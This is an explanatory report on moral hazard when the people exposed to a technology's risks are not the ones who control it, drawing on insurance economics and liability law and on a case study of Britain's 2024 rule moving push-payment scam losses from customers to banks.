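# Moral hazard when the people most exposed to a technology's risks are not the ones best placed to reduce them

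## What the mismatch is and when it becomes moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss and cannot observe or enforce that care. The term comes from insurance, where companies worried that homeowners with fire policies would stop guarding against fire. Economists have since applied it to employees, doctors, company directors and almost anyone else who acts on another's behalf. The idea also applies to technologies that mainly endanger people who have no part in running them. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant, boards an airliner or asks a chatbot for advice can do very little to make the technology safer. Its engineers, managers and owners can do a great deal, but they may lose much less than the neighbour or the passenger if it fails.

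In this report, the exposed party is whoever suffers the harm, and the party in control is whoever makes the choices that most affect how likely or severe the harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, says that the people most vulnerable to AI risks are not always the ones best positioned to mitigate them, and that this "constitutes a form of moral hazard". The mismatch is hard to dispute, but the inference to moral hazard is less secure, because the same mismatch holds for almost every airline passenger and surgical patient, and few people conclude that pilots and surgeons must therefore be careless. The history of the term shows what else moral hazard requires.

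### From fire insurance to hidden action

The economic analysis begins with *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963), a study of why the market for medicine works so differently from other markets. Insurers would like the event they insure against to be outside the policyholder's control, but it never entirely is. Most house fires are bad luck, but carelessness makes them more likely, and a policyholder can also commit arson. In medicine, the bill depends on the illness, which doctor the patient chooses, and how freely that doctor uses services the insurer pays for. Insurers had already responded with coinsurance, which requires the patient to pay a fraction of each bill.

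Arrow still thought the case for insurance overwhelming, and wanted governments to supply it where markets did not. The economist Mark Pauly objected in 1968 that complete cover might be undesirable. His comment, reprinted as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), said that a person with full insurance demands care "as though it had a zero price". The extra cost is spread over everybody's premiums, so no single patient gains by holding back. Pauly insisted that this was a matter "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reproduces that passage in its retrospective *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. Arrow conceded the point about complete insurance in a reply printed directly after Pauly's comment.

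Pauly's patients overspend after they fall ill, whereas the carelessness that matters for plants and aircraft comes before the accident. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) calls the first kind of moral hazard ex post and the second ex ante. In the paper's account of the ex ante kind, an insured homeowner pays the full cost of precautions but collects only part of the benefit, which an uninsured homeowner would collect in full, and so buys too few.

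An insurer can write some precautions into a policy, such as the number of fire extinguishers or how often somebody inspects the boiler. It cannot specify how much attention a driver pays to the road, because neither the insurer nor a court could tell afterwards. Economists call this hidden action, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gave it a general form. One party, the agent, chooses an action, which combines with luck to produce an outcome. The other party, the principal, sees only the outcome and has to guess at the action, since a bad result may come from poor work or from misfortune. If the principal could see the action, a contract could penalise any departure from the right one, and the two could share the risk however suited them best. When the principal cannot see it, the agent's reward has to depend on results, which makes an agent who dislikes risk bear losses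 from bad luck as well as from bad work. Even the best contract of this kind is therefore worse than the one they could write if the action were visible.

Holmstrom's example of a repairman illustrates how far effort can fall short when the owner can't see it. The repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays a flat wage and requires an effort of 1, in the units of the example. If the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the best contract pays more for longer runs, and the repairman puts in an effort of one half, so the machine runs half as long on average. If the owner paid a flat wage without seeing the effort, the repairman would put in none.

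Holmstrom describes two remedies. An agent who does not mind risk can take on the whole outcome, good or bad, and so has every reason to work properly. Any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can also make both sides better off, which helps to explain why employers supervise staff even though supervision misses so much. With a hazardous technology, the first remedy makes the party in control bear the loss, and the second lets someone else observe what that party is doing.

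### How moral hazard differs from an externality

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision and are not compensated. Arrow's example was a person who skips an immunisation and endangers other people's health as well as their own. In an ideal price system, that person would have to compensate everyone they endangered, but Arrow thought it was obvious that such a system could not work in practice.

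An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it, while moral hazard is a change in behaviour that occurs when someone else bears the cost. Either can occur without the other. A smelter whose emissions are metered and inspected can meet every standard and still damage crops downwind without paying for them, which is an externality but involves no hidden lapse in care. An insured driver who stops bothering to lock the car creates moral hazard without harming a bystander, because the insurer agreed to cover the loss and charged a premium for it.

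Textbooks often limit moral hazard to parties to a contract. Parra and Winter describe it as arising between parties to an incomplete contract, one that leaves some of the relevant behaviour unspecified. An insurer and a policyholder have such a contract, but a firm that pollutes a river has none with the city downstream that drinks from it. Parra and Winter call this limit "tenuous", however. If we follow Thomas Hobbes in treating law and social norms as a contract among all members of a society, every externality involves moral hazard.

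Many writers use the term in the looser sense without relying on Hobbes. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) applies it to situations in which people tend to take more risk when someone else would bear the costs. That definition includes neither a contract nor hidden action. Saeri and colleagues use the term similarly later in their paper, where they find "classic moral hazard" when harms fall on users and the wider community while the responsible companies face competitive pressure against precaution. Their sources for this are an economics paper on externalities under imperfect information and an article on who is responsible for the actions of learning machines.

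The loose usage is acceptable, but if every uncompensated harm counts as moral hazard, the label no longer indicates whether the party in control is taking less care than it should, or what would induce it to take more. The strict usage is too narrow because it requires a contract. A chatbot's user has a contract with the company that runs it, the terms of service, while a stranger whom a criminal defrauds using the same chatbot has none. Yet the company's precautions protect both people, and neither can inspect those precautions. For technological risk, it seems best to drop the contract requirement and keep the rest. Moral hazard then requires a party in control that escapes some of the loss, and exposed people who either cannot see how much care that party takes or cannot make it take more.

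### The patient and the surgeon

A patient under anaesthetic has the most at stake in the operation and can do the least about it. If this mismatch were enough to create moral hazard, surgery would be close to the worst case. Moral hazard is still a reasonable worry there. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture (2018) lists a doctor treating a patient among the relationships that the hidden-action model fits. Arrow made the same point without the model, arguing that the patient knows less than the physician and so "cannot completely enforce standards of care".

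Arrow went on to describe institutions that stand in for the enforcement the patient cannot supply. Professional norms oblige the physician to put the patient's welfare first. Licensing and medical schools keep out the untrained. Courts generally refuse to honour contract terms that excuse a party from liability in advance, so a surgeon cannot rely on a waiver signed by the patient. Arrow also guessed that hospital treatment and surgery suffer less from moral hazard than general practice does, because colleagues casually inspect the work. He was thinking of insurers' bills rather than patients' safety, but a nurse who would notice an unnecessary operation could also notice careless surgery.

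These checks are imperfect. A colleague of Arrow's pointed out to him that licences guarantee training but not good performance as medical technology changes. Still, a surgeon who botches operations could lose their reputation, a lawsuit and perhaps their licence, so the patient is in quite a different position from someone whom nobody protects.

Moral hazard requires both that the person who can reduce a risk does not bear the loss and that nobody else can check and enforce that person's care. Passengers cannot see how carefully a pilot flies, but the pilot is on the aircraft and shares the risk. A demolition contractor might lose nothing if a wall fell on the neighbouring house, but may still work carefully if an inspector on the site has the power to stop the job. Without the inspector, the contractor's situation would meet both requirements.

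Saeri and colleagues make a similar point in their discussion. The public is most vulnerable to aviation failures, drug side-effects and nuclear meltdowns, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them, a division the paper describes as standard. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low public tolerance for risk bridge the gap. The comparable mechanisms for AI, in their judgement, are "nascent or absent". The argument depends on this last claim. Their opening sentence is too quick, because a mismatch alone is not moral hazard, though one with no working mechanism to bridge it very probably produces some. How much depends on what share of the harm AI companies expect to pay for and how far outsiders can check their precautions. A survey of who is vulnerable and who is responsible does not measure either.

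### Who carries the risk, who gains and who decides

The discussion so far has involved only two parties. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes three roles, the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker, and one person can hold several of them. The analyst first assigns the roles, next looks for ethically problematic combinations, and then considers rights, power and the distribution of risks and benefits.

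A solo climber makes the decisions, gets the benefit and faces the risk. An airline passenger faces the risk and gets the benefit, but decides little beyond whether to buy a ticket. A family living under the flight path may never fly, so it faces the risk without the benefit or any say in the decisions. The airline's owners make the decisions and get the benefit without having to be on the plane.

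The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) helps explain why some of these combinations look worse than others. If each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, that right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive through a town where anybody else lived. The entry suggests that reciprocity may explain when the right gives way. One resident may expose another to the dangers of driving because the other may do the same in return. More generally, a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the risk bearer's advantage.

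By that standard, the worrying cases are people who bear a risk without benefiting from it or having a say in it, and decision-makers who take the benefit without bearing any of the risk. People who live near a reactor cannot impose a comparable danger on its operator, so simple reciprocity is impossible and some other advantage has to replace it.

The decision-maker who gains without sharing the danger also has a motive to economise on safety, which connects this ethical analysis to the economic one. But unfairness and lack of care are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. If a government compensates a plant's neighbours out of general taxation, their exposure may well become fair, but the operator has no more reason to take care than before. If the government instead fines the operator and keeps the money, the operator has a reason to take care, but the neighbours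 receive no compensation.

Pauly thought moral hazard had little to do with morality. Braynen replies that the concept is not morally neutral, because moral hazard shifts costs from one person to another and any such shift needs a justification, though there may be a good one. In one of his examples, a low-income family enrols its children in school sports only when they have medical insurance. Insurance leads the children to take more risk, but if every child has a claim to take part in sport, justice may require this.

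### Who ought to pay

Lawyers approach the mismatch by asking who should bear the loss. According to Harvard's teaching page *Legal Theory*, many economists regard tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, as a way of minimising the combined cost of injuries and the precautions against them. On this view, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is a waste, so there can be too much safety.

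The party best placed to reduce a risk is the one that can do so at the lowest cost. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, call it the cheapest cost avoider. If a factory can fit a guard to a lawnmower for ten dollars, and thousands of owners would otherwise have to mow carefully every weekend for years, the factory is the cheapest cost avoider, even though each owner could have prevented his own accident.

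Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, courts already found a party at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. To apply the test, a court has to work out which precautions were available and what each would have achieved. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court decide only which party was in the better position to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court would leave the loss with that party, without having to determine the right precaution.

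The party best placed to reduce a risk can vary from hazard to hazard within a single technology. A general-purpose AI developer (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models usable for many tasks) can change the model itself. A deployer (an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work) cannot, but it may be able to check the output for one narrow purpose far more cheaply. Saeri and colleagues apply the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, without using the term, when they favour the developer for the gravest risks. They argue that a safeguard in the model works against many dangers at once, while deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale.

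Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Hidden action is therefore a problem in negligence cases, because someone has to establish what the injurer did. Strict liability requires only proof of the harm and its cause.

### A model of care

Much of the foregoing fits into a single expression. Let c be what the party in control spends on care, p the probability of an accident given that care, and H the harm an accident would do. The cost to society is c + p·H. The party in control has a different sum in view, namely

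c + s·p·H

where s is the borne share, the fraction of the expected harm that the party in control itself expects to pay for. It picks the level of care that makes this sum smallest.

Suppose an accident at a plant would do $100 million of harm. If the operator takes no care, the chance of an accident is 5%. Spending $1 million on basic care cuts the chance to 2%, and spending $2 million on full care cuts it to 0.5%.

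| Option | Expected harm | Operator's cost at s = 1 (also society's cost) | Operator's cost at s = 0.6 | Operator's cost at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | $5m | $5m | $3m | **$1.5m** |
| Basic care | $2m | $3m | **$2.2m** | $1.6m |
| Full care | $0.5m | **$2.5m** | $2.3m | $2.15m |

An operator that bears the whole loss chooses full care, which is best for society. If it bears 0.6 of the loss, it takes only basic care, and if it bears 0.3, it takes none. The operator switches from full to basic care when its share falls below two thirds, and from basic care to none when its share falls below one third.

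In the middle case, an operator with a borne share of 0.6 spends $1 million on precautions and cuts the risk by more than half. It does not spend a second million, which would prevent another $1.5 million of expected harm, because only $0.9 million of that saving would be its own. So even a good deal of care does not show that moral hazard is absent. As the borne share falls, the operator first drops the precautions that prevent the least harm per dollar. Stopping at basic care costs society an extra $0.5 million, while taking no care costs it an extra $2.5 million.

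A borne share can fall below 1 for ordinary reasons. If half of all victims never trace the harm to its source and the rest settle for 60% of their losses, the operator's share is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the operator faces a $100 million judgment and can pay only the $30 million it has in assets. Lawyers call such an operator judgment-proof. Lost customers or a damaged reputation raise the share even without a court judgment.

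Liability insurance then reduces the injurer's incentive to take care, unless the insurer monitors the injurer's precautions. Parra and Winter suspect that companies often buy such insurance as much for the insurer's advice on managing risk as for the money. They also show that the best form of policy depends on what care affects. If care affects only the chance of a loss, the best policy has a deductible, so the policyholder pays the first part of any claim. If care affects only the size of the loss, the best policy covers small losses in full and leaves the policyholder to pay part of every large one. A liability cap, which is a legal or contractual limit on what an injurer can be made to pay, does the opposite of this second policy, because the injurer pays for small accidents but not for the part of a large one that exceeds the cap. If their reasoning carries over from insurance to liability,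 a cap most weakens the precautions that keep a bad accident from becoming a catastrophe.

The figures so far assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule where the court treats full care as reasonable care, an operator that takes full care spends $2 million and owes nothing after an accident. One that takes less care owes whatever damages can be collected. At a borne share of 0.6, basic care would cost the operator $2.2 million, so full care is now the cheapest option, and it remains so down to a share of one half. Negligence is more robust here than strict liability because the final step up to full care eliminates the operator's liability, whereas under strict liability that step only reduces it.

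But this depends on whether the court can tell basic care from full care. If it can't, the operator takes basic care, spends $1 million and pays no damages, even with a borne share of 1. Under strict liability, the same operator would take full care even if nobody were watching. The choice between the rules depends partly on whether injurers' inability to pay or outsiders' inability to verify care is the worse problem in a given industry.

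Negligence and strict liability also lead to different levels of activity, as Steven Shavell worked out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing for accidents, so they keep expanding the activity until one more unit brings them no benefit, even though each unit adds to other people's accident losses. In the example, a plant run with full care still carries $0.5 million of expected harm. An operator who would clear $0.3 million from one more plant, after paying for the care, builds it under negligence but not under strict liability. Building it leaves society $0.2 million worse off.

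The expression also helps distinguish moral hazard from similar failures. An operator may believe that the chance of an accident without any care is 1% when it is really 5%. Even with a borne share of 1, that operator expects to lose only $1 million and sees no point in spending $1 million on basic care. This is a mistake about p, and higher damages will not correct it. Competition instead raises c. Suppose the delay from full care would lose the operator $1 million of business to a rival. Full care then costs it $3.5 million in total, against $3 million for basic care, so it stops at basic care even though it would pay for every dollar of harm. Saeri and colleagues count such pressure as part of the moral hazard and also call it a collective-action problem. The second description is better, because a rule binding all the rivals would address the pressure more directly than a higher borne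 share for any one of them.

### Whether compensation makes exposed people careless

If people take less care when someone else pays, the same should be true of victims. Requiring the party in control to compensate everyone it harms may lead the exposed people to stop protecting themselves, which would shift the moral hazard from that party to them.

For some technologies, moral hazard among the people exposed to the risk isn't a concern, because they can do nothing to reduce it. Surveys of accident law such as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) distinguish unilateral accidents, in which only the injurer's care makes a difference, from bilateral ones, in which the victim's care does too. A family living under a flight path has no precautions to neglect, but a driver does, as does a bank customer who receives a suspicious phone call.

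Even in bilateral cases, the size of the effect matters more than its existence. Raising the borne share of the operator above from 0.3 to 1 lowers the cost to society from $5 million to $2.5 million. To cancel that gain, careless victims would have to raise the chance of an accident when the operator takes full care from 0.5% to 3%. An increase that large could happen where the victim's own conduct is the main cause of loss, but it is hard to imagine for a nuclear plant.

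The party in control can be charged for harm without fully compensating the victim. A fine paid to the state raises the share of the loss that party bears and leaves victims with every reason to be careful. A deductible leaves victims with a small stake while still covering ruinous losses, and a court can reduce the award of a claimant who was plainly at fault.

The evidence on how insured people behave is mixed. Arrow treated it as a common observation that wide medical insurance increases the demand for treatment. But Braynen cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American study, which found that people who had to pay more of their own medical costs did not take better care of themselves, and that rates of smoking and obesity did not change. This is limited evidence against a general rule that compensation makes people careless, because a smoker with full insurance still faces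 lung disease, which no insurer can refund. A victim whose loss is purely financial and fully refunded has no such private reason for caution.

A proper test would need a change in compensation that was not caused by a change in the danger, and a comparable group that the change did not affect. It would have to measure what people do, such as whether they heed a warning or check a payee's name, because claims may rise only because compensation gives people more reason to report losses. Ideally, the refund would vary, so that researchers could compare people who recover everything with people who bear the first hundred pounds. The test should also record what the party in control did over the same period, because its precautions could improve enough to reduce total losses even as victims grew more careless. Britain's decision to move certain fraud losses from bank customers to the banks comes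 fairly close to such a test.

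## Bank fraud in Britain: moving losses from customers to banks

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

In the early 1990s, many British bank customers said their statements showed cash-machine withdrawals they had never made. According to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*, banks usually replied that their computers were highly secure and that the customer, or more often the customer's spouse, must be to blame. When customers kept complaining, the banks took some of them to court for deception.

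In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed transactions. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson wrote that banks in those three countries became careless until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

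The British arrangement met both conditions for moral hazard. Customers bore the losses, and they could neither inspect the bank's systems nor make the bank improve them. Yet the law nominally protected them. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, points to an Act of 1882 under which a bank that paid out on a forged cheque bore the loss and could not use its terms and conditions to pass it on. The law never changed, but the wave of disputed withdrawals helped to erode this protection in practice. A customer can show a court a forged signature, but the record of a cash withdrawal is held on the bank's own computer. If customers can hardly ever win, the bank bears only a small share of the losses, regardless of the statute.

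The security lapses were simple. Anderson (2015), in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, recalled acting as an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. Banks had printed full account numbers on receipts, which helped thieves who had watched a customer type a PIN. They had also stored the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a criminal could put somebody else's account number on his own card and use his own PIN. Anderson had earlier surveyed retail banking in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures rather than code-breaking. Mistakes like these cost little to avoid, so they suggest inattention more than a shortage of money.

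The finding about spending is harder to explain. In the simple model of care, a bank that bears less of the loss spends less on precautions, but the British banks spent more. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, admitted that this had puzzled him since at least 1994. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian suggested to him that the cause was moral hazard, with British banks growing lazy because the law had shielded them. That may well be right, but Varian was explaining a result that both men already knew, and his explanation works only if moral hazard affects how well a bank spends rather than how much. The high spending could also have been a response to an epidemic of fraud that the banks' earlier carelessness had caused.

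The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers four countries whose banks, criminals and payment systems differed in many other ways, and the 2001 paper gives no figures for fraud or for spending. Banks' own records would tend to make Britain look better than it was, because a British bank that blamed the customer had no reason to record a fraud, while an American bank that refunded the customer did. Anderson still found Britain worse, which strengthens the evidence. The comparison gives some support for the direction of the effect but almost none for its size. A stronger test would follow one country as it changes its rule, as Britain later did for another kind of fraud.

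### What the 2024 rule changed

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks somebody into sending money, for example by pretending to be the victim's bank or advertising goods that do not exist. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Frontier Economics wrote for the Payment Systems Regulator. Unlike the victim of a disputed cash withdrawal, who may have done nothing, the victim of a push payment scam makes the payment, so the customer's care matters as well as the bank's.

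From 2019, many large banks followed a voluntary code to refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when the customer had ignored warnings. Customers of other firms had no such promise. On 7 October 2024, the regulator made refunds compulsory for transfers between British accounts over Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday bank transfers. The Bank of England adopted similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments.

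A victim now reports the scam to their own bank, which has two hours to notify the firm that received the money. The victim's bank decides whether the claim qualifies and normally has five business days to pay, though it can pause that deadline while it gathers information. It must refund up to £85,000, and the receiving firm then reimburses it for half. The victim's bank may withhold the first £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

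The rule changed the receiving firm's position most. Criminals need an account to collect the money, often a "mule" account that belongs to somebody else. The firm that provides the account is well placed to notice fraud because, unlike the victim's bank, it can check who is opening the account and see when a student's account that usually holds £200 receives £9,000 and empties within the hour. But before the rule, the receiving firm generally owed the victim nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for it.

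The estimate below uses the refund rates that Frontier Economics calculated to show roughly how each party's share of the losses changed. It assumes that receiving firms always pay their half of each refund.

| Firm | Share of scam losses borne before the rule | Share borne after |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, in the voluntary code | 64% | about 37% |
| Victim's bank, outside the code | 16% | about 18% |
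| Receiving firm | none | about 33% |

These are averages over all confirmed scams, including some that the rule does not cover. On a claim that qualifies in full, each side pays half. The table shows that the rule did not raise every bank's stake. A bank that had followed the code now recovers half of each refund from the other side, and Frontier Economics acknowledges that this could weaken the bank's incentive to stop outgoing scams. Refunds to customers of banks outside the code roughly doubled, but those banks now share the bill, so their average stake in their own customers' losses barely changed.

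Firms outside the code nevertheless described the rule as a large new exposure, probably thinking of the half they would owe on every qualifying claim and the scam money arriving in their accounts. One told Frontier Economics that the prospect of refunds led to a review under its chief executive. The firm then introduced new machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. A firm that had followed the code said that without the rule it would not have made a major change to its mule-account controls at that time.

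Because a receiving firm pays only half of each refund, it has no financial reason to buy a detection system that costs more than half of the refunds it would prevent, even if the banking industry as a whole would gain. Charging the receiving firm for the full refund would solve that problem, but the victim's bank would then have no financial reason to question a suspicious payment.

Since October 2023 the regulator has also published fraud and refund rates for the 14 largest banking groups, along with some figures for smaller firms that receive a lot of scam money. Most firms told Frontier Economics that they used these tables to compare themselves with rivals, but few considered them a main reason to invest. Customers did not noticeably leave the firms that ranked badly. Information about an agent's care helps when somebody, such as an employer or an insurer, acts on it, but bank customers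 mostly did not.

### What happened to fraud

The rule applied to every firm from the same day, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Instead, it compared the first twelve months of compulsory refunds with a baseline of April to December 2023. It treated the first nine months of 2024 as a transition because firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. It used monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, along with a survey and 25 interviews.

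Adjusted for the usual summer peak, the value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, a fall of £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. Frontier Economics tested this estimate by starting the transition three months earlier or later, and found falls of between £5.5 million and £7 million a month. Scam losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent, so changes in the volume of payments do not explain the result.

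These checks make it fairly clear that fraud was lower in the second period, but not why. A law that gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule. The regulator also extended Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks the name on the receiving account, to more firms in 2023 and 2024. Frontier Economics points out that the largest banking groups, with about 90% of transactions, had used the service since 2020. That limits the extension's effect on the national total, but it may have mattered a good deal at the smaller firms it reached. On the other hand, fraud might have risen without the refund rule, because online payments were growing and criminals had better AI tools. In that case, the rule prevented more than £73 million a year.

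Differences between firms provide better evidence. Before the rule, the worst receiving firms took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best. The five with the highest rates then cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut. Among victims' banks, the five with the highest rates cut theirs by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

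This is what one would expect if firms respond to how much they owe, since a firm that receives more scam money owes more in refunds. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway, and the worst performers also had the cheapest improvements left to make. Chance alone seems unlikely to have halved the rate at all five of the worst receiving firms, and the interviews describe managers making decisions because of the refunds they expected to owe. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. The case is stronger for receiving firms, whose share of refunds rose from nothing to half, than for victims' banks.

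Refunds to victims also rose, from 54% of losses to 65%, although individual firms' rates still ranged from 21% to 94%. The total amount refunded did not change, because the higher rate applied to less fraud. Frontier Economics scaled up answers from 17 firms to estimate that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detection and prevention. Subtracting that from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

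The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher refund rate, 88% over the 18 months to March 2026. Unlike the 65%, this figure leaves out claims that firms judged not to qualify. It is a reasonable guide to whether firms honour the claims they accept, but the 65% is more useful to a victim who wants to know the chance of getting money back.

### Why another count shows fraud rising

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that push payment losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026). This conflicts with the evaluation mainly because UK Finance dates a scam by the day the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics uses the day the victim sent the money.

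Suppose a man puts £20,000 into an investment in March 2024 and discovers in September 2025 that it was fake. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, under the refund rule, although he sent the money six months before the rule began. Such delays are common. One claims company's cases suggest that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Claims closed in 2025 therefore partly reflect fraud from 2023 and 2024, so measuring the rule's effect requires the date of each payment.

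Dating by payment has the opposite weakness, because recent scams have not all come to light. To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which covered about 80% of the value in the baseline period. This limit is most likely to exclude investment scams. The firms supplied their data in December 2025, when a scam from September was only about three months old, so losses in the last few months may look lower than they were. This could not account for the whole fall, because it affects only three or four of the twelve months. Ruth Ray of UK Finance made the fair point, in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026), that payment dates alone give "an incomplete picture".

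When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the data closely matched UK Finance's figures, which suggests that both bodies are measuring the same frauds. But claims in that comparison were still about 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, a rise that slow reporting of investment scams cannot explain. Fraud may instead have dropped around the time the rule began and then started to climb again. The number of scam payments followed that path, averaging 39,600 a month in the baseline period and 34,700 under the rule, but reaching 44,600 in June 2025. Most of the later payments were small, and criminals had begun asking victims to split large sums to avoid the banks' checks.

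Newer figures make a lasting fall look less likely. Push payment losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, and the number of cases rose by 25%, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Investment fraud was again the largest category. But losses to purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives, also rose by 24%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026). Buyers usually notice within weeks that nothing has arrived, so most of that increase must come from recent fraud.

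The Payment Systems Regulator's figures are less worrying. Firms closed about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025, while refunds reached a record £72.6 million. UK Finance covers more kinds of payment and account, which may explain part of the difference. Neither series shows what would have happened without the rule, so refunds may still be keeping fraud lower than it would otherwise have been. But the 21% fall covers only the first year and should not be treated as permanent.

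### Whether refunds made customers careless

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had stopped worrying about scams once banks had to pay, as critics of the rule had expected them to. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up after it. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% because they concluded that the customer had invented the fraud. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, firms rejected 2% of claims for lack of care in the first quarter of 2026.

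Rejections are a poor measure of caution, however. A bank has to show gross negligence, and several firms said this was hard even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, which probably reflects the firms' policies more than their customers' behaviour. Nobody recorded comparable rejections before the rule, so there is no trend to examine. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the whole increase occurred at medium-sized and large firms that had stayed outside the voluntary code.

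Staff at one bank told Frontier Economics that customers no longer had any reason to check before buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Firms expected carelessness to appear first in small purchases like this, and the number of payments in purchase scams rose by more than 10% after the rule began. Carelessness could explain the rise, but so could the growth of online payments and the splitting of single scams into several transfers. Consumer groups said there was no evidence of widespread carelessness.

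The best reason to doubt that the rule made customers much less careful is that few of them knew about it. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and about half of the victims had not tried to get their money back. The first year was therefore a weak test of how customers will behave once the guarantee is familiar. In the same survey, 53% of people who had already received a refund felt confident of being refunded in future, compared with 25% of people who had never fallen for a scam. Such confidence could lead to carelessness later, though the survey did not show that it had.

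The optional £100 deduction could help test whether customers take more care when they could bear part of a loss. Firms outside the old code applied it in 93% of cases, while members of the code applied it in 53%. Researchers could compare how often customers with and without the deduction go ahead with a payment after a warning. They would need to allow for other differences between the firms and for vulnerable customers, who are exempt.

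Victims also lose more than money. About 85% of those in the regulator's survey reported long-term effects, and a refund does not remove the shame or the loss of trust, so even customers who are fully refunded still have some reason to be careful. That reason is presumably stronger for someone whom a fraudster courted for months than for someone who lost £60 on a concert ticket. The evidence so far counts against a large increase in carelessness, but it could easily have missed a small one among people making minor purchases.

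### Where fraud moved and where it begins

Refunds do not cover payments to foreign accounts or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Consumers' losses to scams that used foreign accounts were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offsets most of the estimated benefit. Frontier Economics adds £18 million to the benefit for scams that victims had yet to report, subtracts the £39 million and the firms' costs, and estimates a net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year.

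The consultancy still thinks the true result is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That assumption is reasonable, but the positive result depends on it. Attributing all of the foreign increase to the rule is surely too harsh, since some of it would have happened anyway. But the calculation also leaves out any shift to cryptocurrency. Estimated losses there rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though they were already climbing before the regulator settled the rule and fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms also include these scams in their ordinary fraud figures, so part of the increase is already in the main estimate.

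Whether a bank must refund a loss depends on the route the money takes, so criminals can switch to routes the rule does not cover. A bank that stops a £5,000 transfer to a British mule account avoids a refund, but if the criminal then persuades the customer to send the money abroad, the bank owes nothing under the rule. Some firms said their new systems helped against every kind of fraud. Several others, mostly smaller ones, had moved staff and money away from frauds they did not have to refund.

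Banks also encounter a scam late, when the victim is already making a payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) reports that 58% of push payment cases in the first half of 2026 began online and 16% by phone or text, with each route accounting for a third of losses. A social media company can remove a fake investment advertisement before thousands of people see it, whereas a bank sees only separate payments from the people who believed it. Banks can do very little about scams involving small purchases. One firm described prevention of these scams as "almost non-existent", because a £60 payment to a stranger looks like any other and checking them all would overwhelm its staff. An online marketplace that verified its sellers could probably prevent many of them more cheaply than banks could.

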